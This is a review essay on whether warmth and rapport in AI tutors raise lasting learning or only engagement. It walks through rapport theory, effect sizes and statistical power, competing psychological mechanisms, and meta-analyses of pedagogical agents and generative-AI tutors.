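# Does rapport with an AI tutor improve learning or only engagement?

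## What rapport, engagement and learning mean, and how each is measured

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time, usually by setting problems, giving hints and answering questions in conversation. Designers often make these programs friendly because they assume students learn more from a tutor they like. This assumption comes largely from human tutoring. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a paper on applying good tutoring practice to software, describes trust, rapport and care as conditions for deeper learning.

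Suppose two AI tutors teach a student called Ruth to solve 3x + 7 = 22, using the same hints in the same order: subtract 7 from each side, then divide by 3. The first also greets Ruth by name, asks about her weekend, and tells her that the last step was hard and she handled it well. The second gives only the hints. Ruth might like the first tutor better, spend more evenings with it, get more equations right while it is helping her, or do better in Friday's test without its help, and any of these could happen without the others.

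### Warmth and rapport

Warmth is behaviour that signals friendliness and care, such as encouragement, empathy, small talk or the use of a student's name. A designer controls it directly, along with other social cues, which are features that make a machine seem like a social partner (a voice, a face, gestures, polite wording). Rapport is a felt connection between two parties, which a designer can only try to bring about.

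Most research on rapport goes back to *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which divides rapport into three components. Mutual attention means that each party is focused on the other and interested in what the other says or does. Positivity is mutual friendliness and caring. Coordination is the sense of being "in sync". One component can be present without the others. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated but not friendly in that moment, and a warm tutor who keeps misreading a student's question shows only positivity.

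On this account, rapport exists only in interaction, so it cannot be a trait of the tutor. A person who feels warmly towards someone but gets no sign of warmth back does not feel rapport. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal allow that feigned interest can produce the feeling in the other person, so a student might feel rapport with a program that feels nothing. They also propose that positivity matters more at first and coordination matters more as two people get to know each other. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on taking the other's point of view. A single-session experiment therefore measures rapport when positivity matters most, and its result may not hold in the tenth week of a course.

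Warm behaviour can also fail to produce a feeling of rapport. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 introductory computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told each student that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person typed in both sessions. Students rated both tutors favourably, but in interviews they often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. They rated their connection with the tutor labelled human higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

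Researchers usually measure rapport by questionnaire. Kurata, Saeki and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience*, asked 71 Japanese learners of English to rate a human tutor and an on-screen agent on nine items, including whether the partner respected them, listened to them and worked well with them to keep the conversation going. Outside observers can also rate rapport, and *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, uses an eight-item scale that they fill in from video. In robot data, the items on that scale form two groups rather than three, with attention and coordination in one and warmth in the other. When one party is a machine, a questionnaire can measure only the student's side of rapport, which the theory defines as mutual.

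The kind of tutor also affects how rapport can be studied. Most older studies used scripted pedagogical agents, computer characters that teach or accompany a learner using lines written in advance. An LLM tutor generates its replies with a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text. In their survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that the makers of early tutoring systems had to write every feedback rule by hand, whereas a single prompt now produces a fluent conversational tutor. A scripted agent could use friendly words but could hardly respond to what a particular student had just typed, so it was mostly incapable of coordination. Kurata and colleagues replaced their agent's database of scenarios with the language model GPT-4 to allow more give and take. However, a script lets an experimenter add Ruth's name to a sentence and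 change nothing else. Telling a language model to "be encouraging" may also change the length of its hints or how much of the answer they reveal, and a difference in test scores could then come from the hints rather than the encouragement.

### Engagement

*School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) reviewed research on schools and separated three kinds of engagement. Behavioural engagement is participation, which for a tutor means how much a student uses it. Emotional engagement covers reactions such as interest, enjoyment, boredom and anxiety. Cognitive engagement is investment in the work, which includes thinking hard, planning and checking one's own understanding. Software logs record behavioural engagement automatically, as minutes, sessions or problems completed. Researchers mostly have to ask students about enjoyment. Cognitive engagement is the hardest to measure,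 and researchers either ask students about their study strategies or look for signs of it in what students write, such as explanations of their reasoning.

Fredricks and colleagues noted that researchers include effort in their definitions of both behavioural and cognitive engagement, although doing the work is different from trying to master it. A student could finish forty equations in an evening by asking for hints until the answer appears, and would look very engaged in the log. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* cites one study of students tutoring each other in which pairs with more rapport completed more problems, and another in which tutors with stronger rapport were better at getting students to explain their reasoning. The first finding is about behavioural engagement and the second is closer to cognitive engagement. Evidence of learning would be a separate finding, such as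 a gain on a later test.

Questionnaires can also fail to separate rapport from engagement. Kurata and colleagues measured engagement partly by asking learners whether they had favourable feelings towards the partner and felt understood, and rapport partly by asking whether the partner seemed friendly and cared. Scores on two such scales will rise together partly because the questions are so similar, so a correlation between them may tell us little. The items on cognitive engagement were also less consistent with one another than the rapport items. Their Cronbach's alpha, an index of how far the items in a scale agree (1 is perfect), was as low as 0.24 when the partner was human, against 0.73 or more for every part of the rapport scale.

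### Learning

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what can be measured during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later use. Differences in performance don't always reflect differences in learning. They describe a 1969 experiment on ladder climbing in which a group with little rest between attempts climbed fewer rungs during training than a well-rested group, but had caught up when both were tested again after a delay. Some practice conditions even lead to more errors during practice but better results later.

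Ruth's practice score is the number of equations she gets right with hints switched on. It is the weakest evidence of learning, because hints that reveal more of the answer will raise it. An immediate unassisted test, taken with the tutor closed, removes that help but still counts knowledge she may forget by next week. A delayed unassisted test measures what she has retained.

Tests also differ in what they measure. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and transfer as applying them in situations unlike those of the training. Ruth shows retention if she can still solve 4x + 5 = 29 a month later, and transfer if she can turn a word problem about taxi fares into an equation. Researchers can test transfer on the same day or much later. They often use "retention" more loosely, and in many experiments with on-screen characters the "retention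 test" is a recall test taken minutes after the lesson.

Self-reported learning is a student's answer to a question like "How much did you learn today?" It measures how much the student feels they learned, and people often mistake smooth practice for lasting learning. A friendly tutor might well raise Ruth's answer without changing what she can do.

Good studies keep these measures separate. *Designing Emotionally Intelligent Generative AI* (Diordiev, Stenberdt and Makransky, 2025) compared three chatbots in 144 high school students. It tested knowledge and transfer after the lesson and again at a follow-up, and used separate scales for enjoyment and boredom. Of the 88 papers on LLM tutoring that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in real students, and one measured transfer or delayed retention by their criteria. The large literature on LLM tutors therefore contains little evidence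 about lasting learning, though the count doesn't reflect the papers' quality, since many of them set out only to build or check a component.

### Four questions in one

Whether rapport with an AI tutor improves learning or only engagement is really four questions:

1. Does warmth produce rapport?
2. Does it make students use the tutor more, or think harder while they do?
3. Does it raise their scores on unassisted tests?
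4. Does it carry a cost, such as lesson time lost to small talk, praise for wrong answers, or a student who stops working things out alone?

Psychological theories disagree about whether a tutor's warmth should help students learn or interfere. Rapport, engagement and learning also need separate evidence, because showing one doesn't establish the others. For example, encouragement might keep a student working on equations even if she feels no connection with the program.

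Researchers can randomly assign students to a warm or a neutral tutor, but they cannot assign students to feel rapport. When students who report more rapport also score higher, the rapport may have helped them learn, or they may have come to like the tutor because they were already doing well. The strongest evidence is therefore about the tutor's warmth, while claims about rapport itself usually rest on correlations.

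### Effect sizes, and how many students a study needs

Suppose students of the warm tutor average 63 out of 100 on an unassisted test and students of the neutral one average 60, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group) of 15 points. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 3/15 = 0.2. Many studies report g, which is d with a small correction for sample size and is interpreted the same way. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, set the usual conventions of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. With d = 0.2, the average student in the warm group does better than about 58% of the neutral group. That gain is modest, but it would be well worth having if adding a few friendly sentences produced it for a million users.

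A small effect is also hard to detect. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when an effect of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%. With n students in each group, the standard error of the measured d is about √(2/n). For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). This gives n ≈ 15.7/d², so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many students.

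For d = 0.2 the formula gives a little over 390 per group, and Cohen lists 393. Few experiments on tutors have groups near that size. Diordiev and colleagues had three groups of about 48 students each. *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) compared a sociable robot tutor with an unsociable one in groups of 12 and 11 children. The formula slightly underestimates the sample size needed when groups are that small, so the first row below follows a table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*.

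| Students per group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true d of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | 1.2 to 1.3 | about 7% |
| 48 | about 0.57 | about 16% |
| 64 | 0.5 | about 20% |
| 393 | 0.2 | 80% |

These figures assume a simple comparison of two separate groups. Researchers who adjust for a pre-test need only about half as many students if pre-test and final scores correlate at 0.7. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students raises the number again, often by a lot.

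A result of "no significant difference" from a small study is therefore weak evidence that warmth has no effect. Suppose a trial with 48 students per group measures d = 0.1. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the warm tutor could be doing some harm or a fair amount of good. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that enrolled 100 patients, although its plan required 1,800. The investigators declared the two treatments equally effective, but their data were consistent with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Similarly, the 27 students in Vu and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to the supposed human, which may reflect a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

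Small studies can also overstate an effect. With 11 or 12 children per group, a difference must reach about 0.87 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, every significant result from such a study would be at least four times too large or in the wrong direction. The usual remedy is to pool many trials. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only 5 had significant results, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

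## Why warmth might help learning, and why it might hinder it

An AI tutor's friendliness can change a student's test score only if the student responds to it much as she would to friendliness from a person, and then does something differently, such as thinking harder about an equation or coming back the next day. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. Some would increase learning and others would reduce it, and each predicts results that researchers can look for.

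### Treating a computer as a person

Most arguments that warmth helps assume that people respond socially to machines. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people do this automatically, even when they know that a computer has no feelings. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history only people could talk or give praise, so the brain has no separate way of responding to a machine that does the same. This theory, which researchers call "computers are social actors", predicts that students will like a friendly tutor more and treat it more politely. It makes no prediction about learning, so an argument that warmth helps students learn needs further steps.

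In the best-known experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on that machine, and others on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, perhaps because students were being polite to the computer, but each group had only 10 students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The participants may instead have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite on both.

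Neither result is strong evidence about LLM tutors. The computer in these experiments had no voice or face and never called itself "I", and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early studies mostly used single sessions with simple machines that kept no memory of the user. Because chatbots give far more social cues, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat them as social actors, at least while chatbots are still new. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, though, this response will weaken as students get used to them. The original finding also suggests that students may give flattering answers when the tutor itself asks how helpful it was, so researchers should ask that question somewhere else.

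### How warmth might make students think harder

Social agency theory, which the psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues developed, explains how a social response could lead to learning. In *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, Mayer (2023) writes that conversational wording, a human voice or gestures give the learner a sense that someone is there. The learner then tries harder to make sense of the lesson, and so does better on transfer tests. The extra effort comes from a habit of ordinary conversation, in which people assume that a speaker is trying to tell them something relevant and work to understand it. The cue can be as small as changing "the lungs" to "your lungs", as Mayer and his colleagues did in one lesson on breathing.

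Mayer distinguishes three uses of a learner's mental capacity. Essential processing takes in the material, generative processing organises it and connects it with what the learner already knows, and extraneous processing deals with anything that doesn't serve the lesson. Social cues should increase generative processing. Warmth should therefore help more with transfer than with recall, because transfer depends on understanding. It should also help most when a student has capacity to spare and isn't using it. A bored student who finds equations easy might start to think about why the steps work, but a student who is struggling to follow each step has no capacity left for that.

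An early test fits the first prediction. Mayer, Sobko and Mautone found that a human voice narrating an animation about lightning led to better transfer than a synthetic voice, though the results for recall were mixed. Mayer warns that the benefit of conversational wording may not extend to experienced learners or long lessons, and he gives a similar warning about high-achieving students in *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning* (2014). The warning about long lessons matters for a tutor that students use all term. Perhaps learners stop noticing the friendly wording once they are used to it.

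A higher test score can't show that extra effort caused it. *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Mayer and Fiorella, 2021) also considers signalling as an explanation for the effects of on-screen characters. A character who points at the right part of a diagram helps learners find it, and an arrow might do the same.

Lindhaus, Bolin and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the role of social agency in explaining the personalization effect*, tested whether personal wording produces a social response that leads readers to make more effort and learn more. They changed "the" to "your" in 60 places in a 915-word text about the human eye. They then asked readers whether the text felt like a conversation, whether its author seemed likeable and keen to explain, and how much they wanted to understand the subject. In experiments with 66 university students and 77 high-school students, the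 personalised text felt more conversational and, to some extent, its author seemed more likeable, but readers were no more involved in the task and learned no more.

These experiments were small. In the first, 21 students read the plain text and 45 read a personalised version, which gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.74 or more. That experiment would probably have detected an effect of 1.00, the median in the tests that Mayer reviews, but could easily have missed one of 0.42, the size the researchers expected from an earlier meta-analysis.

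Research on classroom teachers suggests another way warmth could help learning. Immediacy is behaviour that signals closeness, such as eye contact, smiling, leaning forward or saying "we". In theory, this closeness makes students more alert, so they pay more attention and take in more. The theory predicts better recall and transfer. A text-only tutor has few ways to show immediacy, so the theory implies a smaller benefit for a chat window than for a robot or an animated face.

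Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, in *Can Less be More?*, propose that in the short term students learn more as a robot becomes more social, but only up to the level of social behaviour they expect. Beyond that level, the mismatch distracts them and they learn less. Over a longer period students adjust their expectations, and a more social robot should then teach better. The proposal is speculative, and the three acknowledge that they had too little data to plot these relationships accurately. It is still useful because it implies that the benefits of warmth should grow over a term as students get used to the robot, whereas Heyselaar's account, in which social responses depend on novelty, implies that they should shrink.

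### How warmth might keep students trying

Politeness theory starts from what the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson called face, the public self-image people want others to respect. People want others to approve of them and not to push them around. Teaching routinely threatens both wishes. "That's wrong" threatens Ruth's wish for approval, and "Subtract 7 from each side" tells her what to do. A polite tutor might say "Good start, let's check that sign together", which builds rapport, or "You could try subtracting 7", which leaves her a choice. If tact spares her embarrassment, she is more likely to try the next problem, and the extra practice improves her algebra.

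This should mainly benefit students who make many mistakes or lack confidence, because students who are usually right seldom need correcting. In *The Politeness Effect*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005) applied the theory to a pedagogical agent and looked for gains in learning.

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that language models tend to use wording that avoids imposing, even where people would rather build rapport. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that politeness differs between cultures, and that systems trained mostly on English text tend to follow the fairly direct norms of English speakers. An LLM tutor told to be polite may therefore hedge its advice without seeming friendly, or use a tone that suits one class and irritates another. Experimenters would have to read the transcripts to know which theory they had tested.

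Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is about motivation over a longer period. It holds that people work more willingly when they feel in control of what they do (autonomy), capable of doing it (competence) and connected to others who care about them (relatedness). Stalmach, Reinck and colleagues build on the theory in *A conceptual impact model of digital support for student self-regulation* to explain how digital tools might help students manage their work and their emotions. A tutor's warmth is meant to provide relatedness. If Ruth feels that the tutor cares how she does, the theory predicts that she will come to care more about the work herself and keep returning to it without a reminder.

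This chain could break in two places. Ruth might not believe that a program cares about her, as students in Vu and colleagues' study often did not. She might also become attached to the tutor but remain indifferent to algebra. She would then come back to talk about her weekend, which would increase her logged minutes but not her scores.

### How warmth might get in the way

Cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can hold and work on only a little new information at once. If a lesson already uses most of a student's capacity, anything extra leaves less for learning. Researchers call interesting but irrelevant facts, jokes or pictures "seductive details". In one of Mayer's examples, students who read a lesson on how a virus causes a cold did worse on a transfer test when the lesson also included facts of this kind about viruses. A tutor's small talk about football might hinder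 learning in the same way if it comes while the student is solving an equation.

The harm from seductive details appears to be real but modest on average. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students, in which students who learned with seductive details scored lower. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026) pooled 177 effect sizes from 50 studies and put the effect at g = −0.16. With an effect of that size, the average student who saw the details would do better than about 44% of those who did not. Mayer and his colleagues found a much larger effect in their own experiments, with a median gain of 0.86 from cutting extraneous material of any kind.

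The effect may also be weaker when learners control the pace, as they do with a chat tutor. Ruth can finish talking about football before she looks at the next equation, so the conversation takes up her time more than her attention.

Few of these studies were about warmth, and some warm behaviour doesn't give the learner more to read. Changing "the lungs" to "your lungs" takes up almost none of the learner's mental capacity, while a story about the tutor's imaginary dog takes up a good deal. Mayer's account can therefore predict that friendly wording helps learning and friendly chat hurts it. The overall result would depend on how much of each a tutor provides and how hard the material is. An experiment that adds both at once can't separate their effects.

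Researchers who warn against seductive details still see a place for humour in lessons. *Seductive details inhibit learning*, a meta-analysis, raises the possibility of a trade-off between lost learning and emotional benefits, which it did not measure. An Edutopia article by a researcher of seductive details recommends leaving them out of learning materials but adds that a laugh can ease tension in a class or build rapport.

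Comfort may also do harm by removing difficulties that students need. Soderstrom and Bjork showed that some conditions that cause more errors during practice lead to better results later. A tutor that tries to keep Ruth comfortable might give hints before she has had time to think, or keep setting the type of equation she can already solve. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, warn that treating AI tutors like people could weaken basic skills that students learn only through struggle. If this argument is right, students would score well in practice but poorly on a delayed unassisted test. However, it applies only if warmth and leniency go together. A tutor can be kind and still refuse to give the answer, and encouragement might even help Ruth keep working on a hard problem for longer.

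Friendship can also make correction harder to give and to hear. A tutor might surround a correction with so much praise that Ruth misses it, because indirect wording that spares her embarrassment also makes the message less clear. She might hide her confusion from a tutor whose good opinion she values. If she says yes out of politeness when the tutor asks whether an explanation made sense, it will move on too soon. If this argument is right, students of a warm tutor will leave more of their errors uncorrected.

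Warmth could also make correction easier to accept, since people often take criticism better from someone they trust. If friendliness matters most early in a relationship, as Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose, any difficulty with correction may be greatest in the first few sessions.

### Time and rate

Some of these theories concern how much a student learns in a given time, and others concern how long the student keeps working. A simple model separates the two:

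learning = minutes of use × learning per minute

Students should learn more per minute when they respond to the tutor as a social partner (social agency) and when it behaves in ways that convey closeness (immediacy). They should learn less per minute if warmth adds to their cognitive load, removes useful difficulty or makes corrections less clear. Politeness and a sense of connection with the tutor should mainly increase the time they spend studying.

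Suppose small talk takes up 15 minutes of every hour with the warm tutor, and the other 45 minutes are as productive as they would be with the neutral tutor. Ruth then learns 25% less per hour, so she needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as long to learn the same amount. In general, if her rate of learning falls by a fraction c, the time she needs rises by a fraction c/(1 − c). A 10% cut requires 11% more time, and a 50% cut requires 100% more.

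Suppose an hour with the neutral tutor raises Ruth's score on a 100-point test by 2.4 points, and an hour with the warm tutor raises it by 1.8. If she uses the neutral tutor for 60 minutes a week, she would need 80 minutes a week with the warm tutor to gain as much.

- **Warmth wins.** Ruth likes the warm tutor so much that she uses it for 100 minutes a week. She gains 3.0 points, although she learns more slowly.
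- **Warmth loses.** She uses it for 70 minutes a week and gains 2.1 points. The company's log shows 17% more engagement, and she has learned about 12% less.

The length of the trial can reverse the result. Heyselaar cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from traditional teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. Suppose Ruth spends 100 minutes a week with the warm tutor for three weeks, then drops to 60. She gains 9.0 points in the first three weeks, compared with 7.2 with the neutral tutor, but over a 12-week term she gains 25.2 points, compared with 28.8.

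The model also assumes that every minute is equally valuable, which favours the warm tutor, because students may learn less from their second hour in a week than from their first. If learning grew with the square root of time, a 25% cut would require 78% more time to make up for it, and even 100 minutes a week would leave Ruth slightly behind. The extra minutes also add to her total study time only if they replace something like television rather than time with her maths textbook. But warmth could matter far more for a student who would otherwise give up in the second week, because she would learn more from a slower tutor than from one she had stopped using.

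A typical laboratory study cannot test the claim that warmth helps by keeping students coming back, because both groups spend the same time with the tutor, perhaps half an hour. It can detect only a difference in how much students learn per minute. Even a large, careful study that found no difference would therefore neither support nor refute the claim. The same is true of a study in which the warm group learned less, since students can make up for a slower rate with more time.

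Some laboratory lessons fix the material and let students take as long as they like. If students with a warm tutor score the same as the others but take longer to finish, they have learned more slowly, so researchers need to report time as well as scores.

A field trial in which students use the tutor as much as they choose measures the combined result of both effects. Researchers have to test everyone who started, because testing only those who finished the course leaves out the students whom warmth might have kept from quitting. Dividing each student's gain by her minutes doesn't reliably give the rate of learning, because students who choose to practise more differ from the rest in motivation and ability. It is better to measure the rate in a fixed-time experiment and the total effect in a free-use trial.

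| Theory | What a warm tutor should change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | How students treat and rate the tutor | Students respond to friendly and neutral tutors in the same way, even when the technology is new to them |
| Social agency | Effort to understand | Students with capacity to spare find the tutor more conversational but try no harder and do no better on transfer |
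| Immediacy | Attention | More cues of closeness lead to no more attention and no better recall |
| Politeness | Persistence after mistakes | Students give up as often after tactful correction as after blunt correction |
| Relatedness | Voluntary use over weeks | Students feel that the tutor cares about them but use it no more than a neutral one |
| Cognitive load and seductive details | Capacity left for the lesson | With time fixed and hard material, students who also get small talk learn just as much |
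| Loss of useful difficulty | Amount of struggle during practice | Students of the warm tutor get more help in practice and still do as well on a delayed unassisted test |
| Difficulty with correction | Response to feedback | Students correct as many errors with a tutor they like as with a neutral one |

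## What reviews and meta-analyses find about social computer tutors

Researchers have compared lessons with and without pedagogical agents for more than twenty years, and several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones, but it is limited to what those studies tested. Studies of social computer tutors have mainly tested whether students learn more with a character on the screen than without one.

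### Lessons with and without an agent

*How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert, 2013) pooled 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found a small but statistically significant benefit for learning. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies published from 2012 to 2019 and found an effect of g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.34) across 32 comparisons with 2,104 participants. The two meta-analyses used different studies, so the second is an independent check on the first.

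A chapter in the handbook edited by Mayer and Fiorella reports effect sizes of g = 0.23 for retention and 0.45 for transfer. Social agency theory predicts a larger benefit for transfer than for retention, but signalling could also produce this difference.

Schroeder and colleagues found that agents helped school pupils more than university students, but Castro-Alonso and colleagues found no reliable difference between age groups. *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), the largest collection of studies on school pupils, reports benefits for both learning and motivation.

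In *A Systematic Review of Pedagogical Agents' Persona, Motivation, and Cognitive Load Implications*, Schroeder and Adesope found signs that students prefer lessons with an agent, but they found gains in motivation only for some groups under some conditions. They also concluded that students may not need to see the agent to get the emotional benefits. If so, a text-only LLM tutor could provide those benefits too.

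An agent could in theory overload students by giving them one more thing to attend to. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 24 studies and found almost no change in load (g = −0.05, a tiny reduction). These studies relied on students' own ratings of load, and the average could hide agents that helped and agents that distracted.

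### Why these results say little about warmth

Suppose half of a class learns to solve equations from an on-screen character who smiles, points at each step and praises correct answers, while the other half sees the same steps with no character. The first group scores 0.20 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test. The pointing may have produced the whole gain. Or it may have raised scores by 0.30, while the praise distracted students and lowered them by 0.10. We can't tell which happened from this experiment, or from averaging the results of fifty like it.

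To find out whether a warm agent beats a neutral one, researchers have to give both groups an agent and change only its warmth. Most of the studies in these meta-analyses didn't do this. Castro-Alonso and colleagues included only studies with a control group that had no agent.

They sorted the agents by their social cues and compared the averages. Agents that gestured did not do reliably better than agents that didn't, and neither did agents with facial expressions compared with those without. Moving agents (g = 0.17) did no better than still ones (g = 0.37). If expressive behaviour made a large difference to learning, these comparisons would probably show some sign of it. But they are comparisons between different experiments, which also differed in subject, age group and lesson. They also cover only how an agent looks and sounds, not encouragement, small talk or the use of a student's name.

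Study design seems to have affected the results as much as the agent did. Experiments that randomly assigned individual students found an average effect of 0.15, while those that assigned whole groups or classes found 0.56. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because a class that gets the agent may also have a better teacher or keener students.

### Agents that show emotion

*Can Affective Agents Improve the Effectiveness of Multimedia Learning?* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to comparing warm agents with neutral ones. It reviews agents designed to influence students' emotions through facial expression, voice, movement or words, a definition taken from Guo and Goh's earlier meta-analysis, *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents*. Some agents only smiled and sounded enthusiastic, while others responded to the student, for example by encouraging her after a wrong answer.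 Most of the control groups had either a neutral agent or none.

| Outcome | Median effect (d) | Studies that found an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.45 | 10 of 16 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.52 | 16 of 17 |
| Load from things irrelevant to the lesson | 0.09 | 1 of 8 |
| Mental effort spent on understanding | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Retention | 0.18 | |
| Comprehension | 0.32 | |
| Transfer | 0.14 | |
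| Any learning outcome | | 14 of 32 |

The effect on motivation was about three times the effect on retention and nearly four times the effect on transfer. The average student with an emotional agent would be more motivated than about 70% of the control group (d = 0.52), but would do better on a transfer test than only about 56% of them (d = 0.14). Of the 32 studies that measured learning, 17 found no significant difference and one found that the agent hindered comprehension.

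These results fit badly with social agency theory, because effort barely changed and the effect on transfer was slightly smaller than on retention. Comprehension improved more, which gives the theory some support. The results fit no better with the idea that emotional agents distract students, since irrelevant load hardly rose.

The medians are only rough estimates of the effect of warmth. They give a study of 30 students the same weight as a study of 300. In studies whose control group had no agent, the measured effect also includes any benefit of having an agent, so the medians may overstate what the emotion added.

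The studies are also small. The comparisons that Castro-Alonso and colleagues pooled averaged about 66 students, or 33 per group, which gives a study roughly a one in eight chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. If the 32 studies of emotional agents were about that size and the true effect were 0.2, only about 4 would have found a significant gain, but 14 did. Emotional agents may work much better in some lessons than in others, or researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished.

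### Why studies of generative AI find larger effects

Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generative AI-Powered Pedagogical Agents Improve Learners' Academic Performance Effectively?*, pooled 27 studies and found an effect of g = 0.401, twice the figure for older on-screen characters. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, update their meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives g = 0.52.

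A 2026 meta-analysis of 52 studies of chatbots, educational games and other agents reports an even larger effect, 0.82. The effect was 0.81 for cognitive outcomes, such as grades and creative thinking, and 0.79 for non-cognitive ones. The 0.79 is hard to believe, because an average should not be higher than all of its parts, and the same analysis gives 0.45 for motivation, 0.42 for attitude, 0.28 for engagement and 0.25 for interest. The last two are not statistically significant. If the 0.79 were right, agents would improve learning and attitudes about equally, contrary to the pattern for emotional agents. The overall effect also falls from 0.82 to 0.49 under a method that gives large studies more weight, because the small studies reported the biggest gains. This often happens when small studies with poor results go unpublished.

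Some of the difference between old and new agents is probably real, because a language model can answer questions that nobody planned for, which a scripted character mostly can't. The studies also make different comparisons. Adding a character to a lesson often leaves the teaching the same, whereas adding a chatbot gives students explanations and feedback that the control group may never get. Strohmaier and colleagues found larger effects when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons than when it replaced them, and when students spent more hours with it. Extra teaching would explain both results even if warmth contributed nothing.

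*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 studies of students learning to program. In three of them, students with AI could still use it in the final exam, so those exams didn't test what they could do unaided. The measured effect differed significantly between these three studies and the rest. Across all 10, the effect on exam results was only 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the studies don't establish whether students learned more or less with AI.

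Publication bias and careless pooling may explain much of the rest. Strohmaier and colleagues describe the case of Wang and Fan's meta-analysis of ChatGPT, one of the most cited, which reported large benefits for learning. Six days after it appeared, another team reanalysed the same data and found substantial publication bias. The journal's editors retracted the paper almost a year later, in April 2026, because of discrepancies in the analysis. O'Neill audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious problems in all of them.

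Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias in their own data and put the average effect between 0.32 and 0.72 with 95% probability. But these meta-analyses measure the effect of giving students an AI tutor or assistant. A friendly chatbot and a curt one with the same explanations both count as AI, so even a reliable effect of 0.5 would not be evidence that friendliness helps.

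### Do relationships "enable" learning?

In *Synthetic relationships with Social Pedagogical Agents in education*, Nouwen, Sturm and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 studies published between 2012 and 2025. Each study measured some aspect of students' relationship with the agent, such as trust, rapport or the feeling that someone is there. The review excluded robots. The studies used such different questionnaires that the researchers could not calculate an average effect, so they grouped the findings by theme.

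They conclude that a relationship with an agent is an "enabling condition" that improves motivation, effort and honesty but doesn't directly raise test scores. In their view, students learn more when the teaching is also good. The 29 studies offer little support for this causal claim, although it would reconcile the mixed results and agrees with the larger effects on motivation in the review of emotional agents.

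Most of the studies consisted of a single session of 15 to 60 minutes. Only one tested students again two weeks later, and it measured their confidence in their own ability, not what they had learned. One study lasted nine days and another followed a 12-week course, but neither compared a long relationship with a short one. If a relationship helps mainly by bringing students back week after week, these studies could hardly have detected that benefit.

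To show that a relationship enables learning, researchers would have to change the agent's behaviour and show that this made students feel closer to it, and that the closeness led to more effort and better scores. In one experiment in the review, however, students worked harder and performed better when an agent smiled and nodded at the right moments, but they did not report more rapport. The nods may have encouraged them to continue without creating a bond, or the questionnaire may have failed to detect one.

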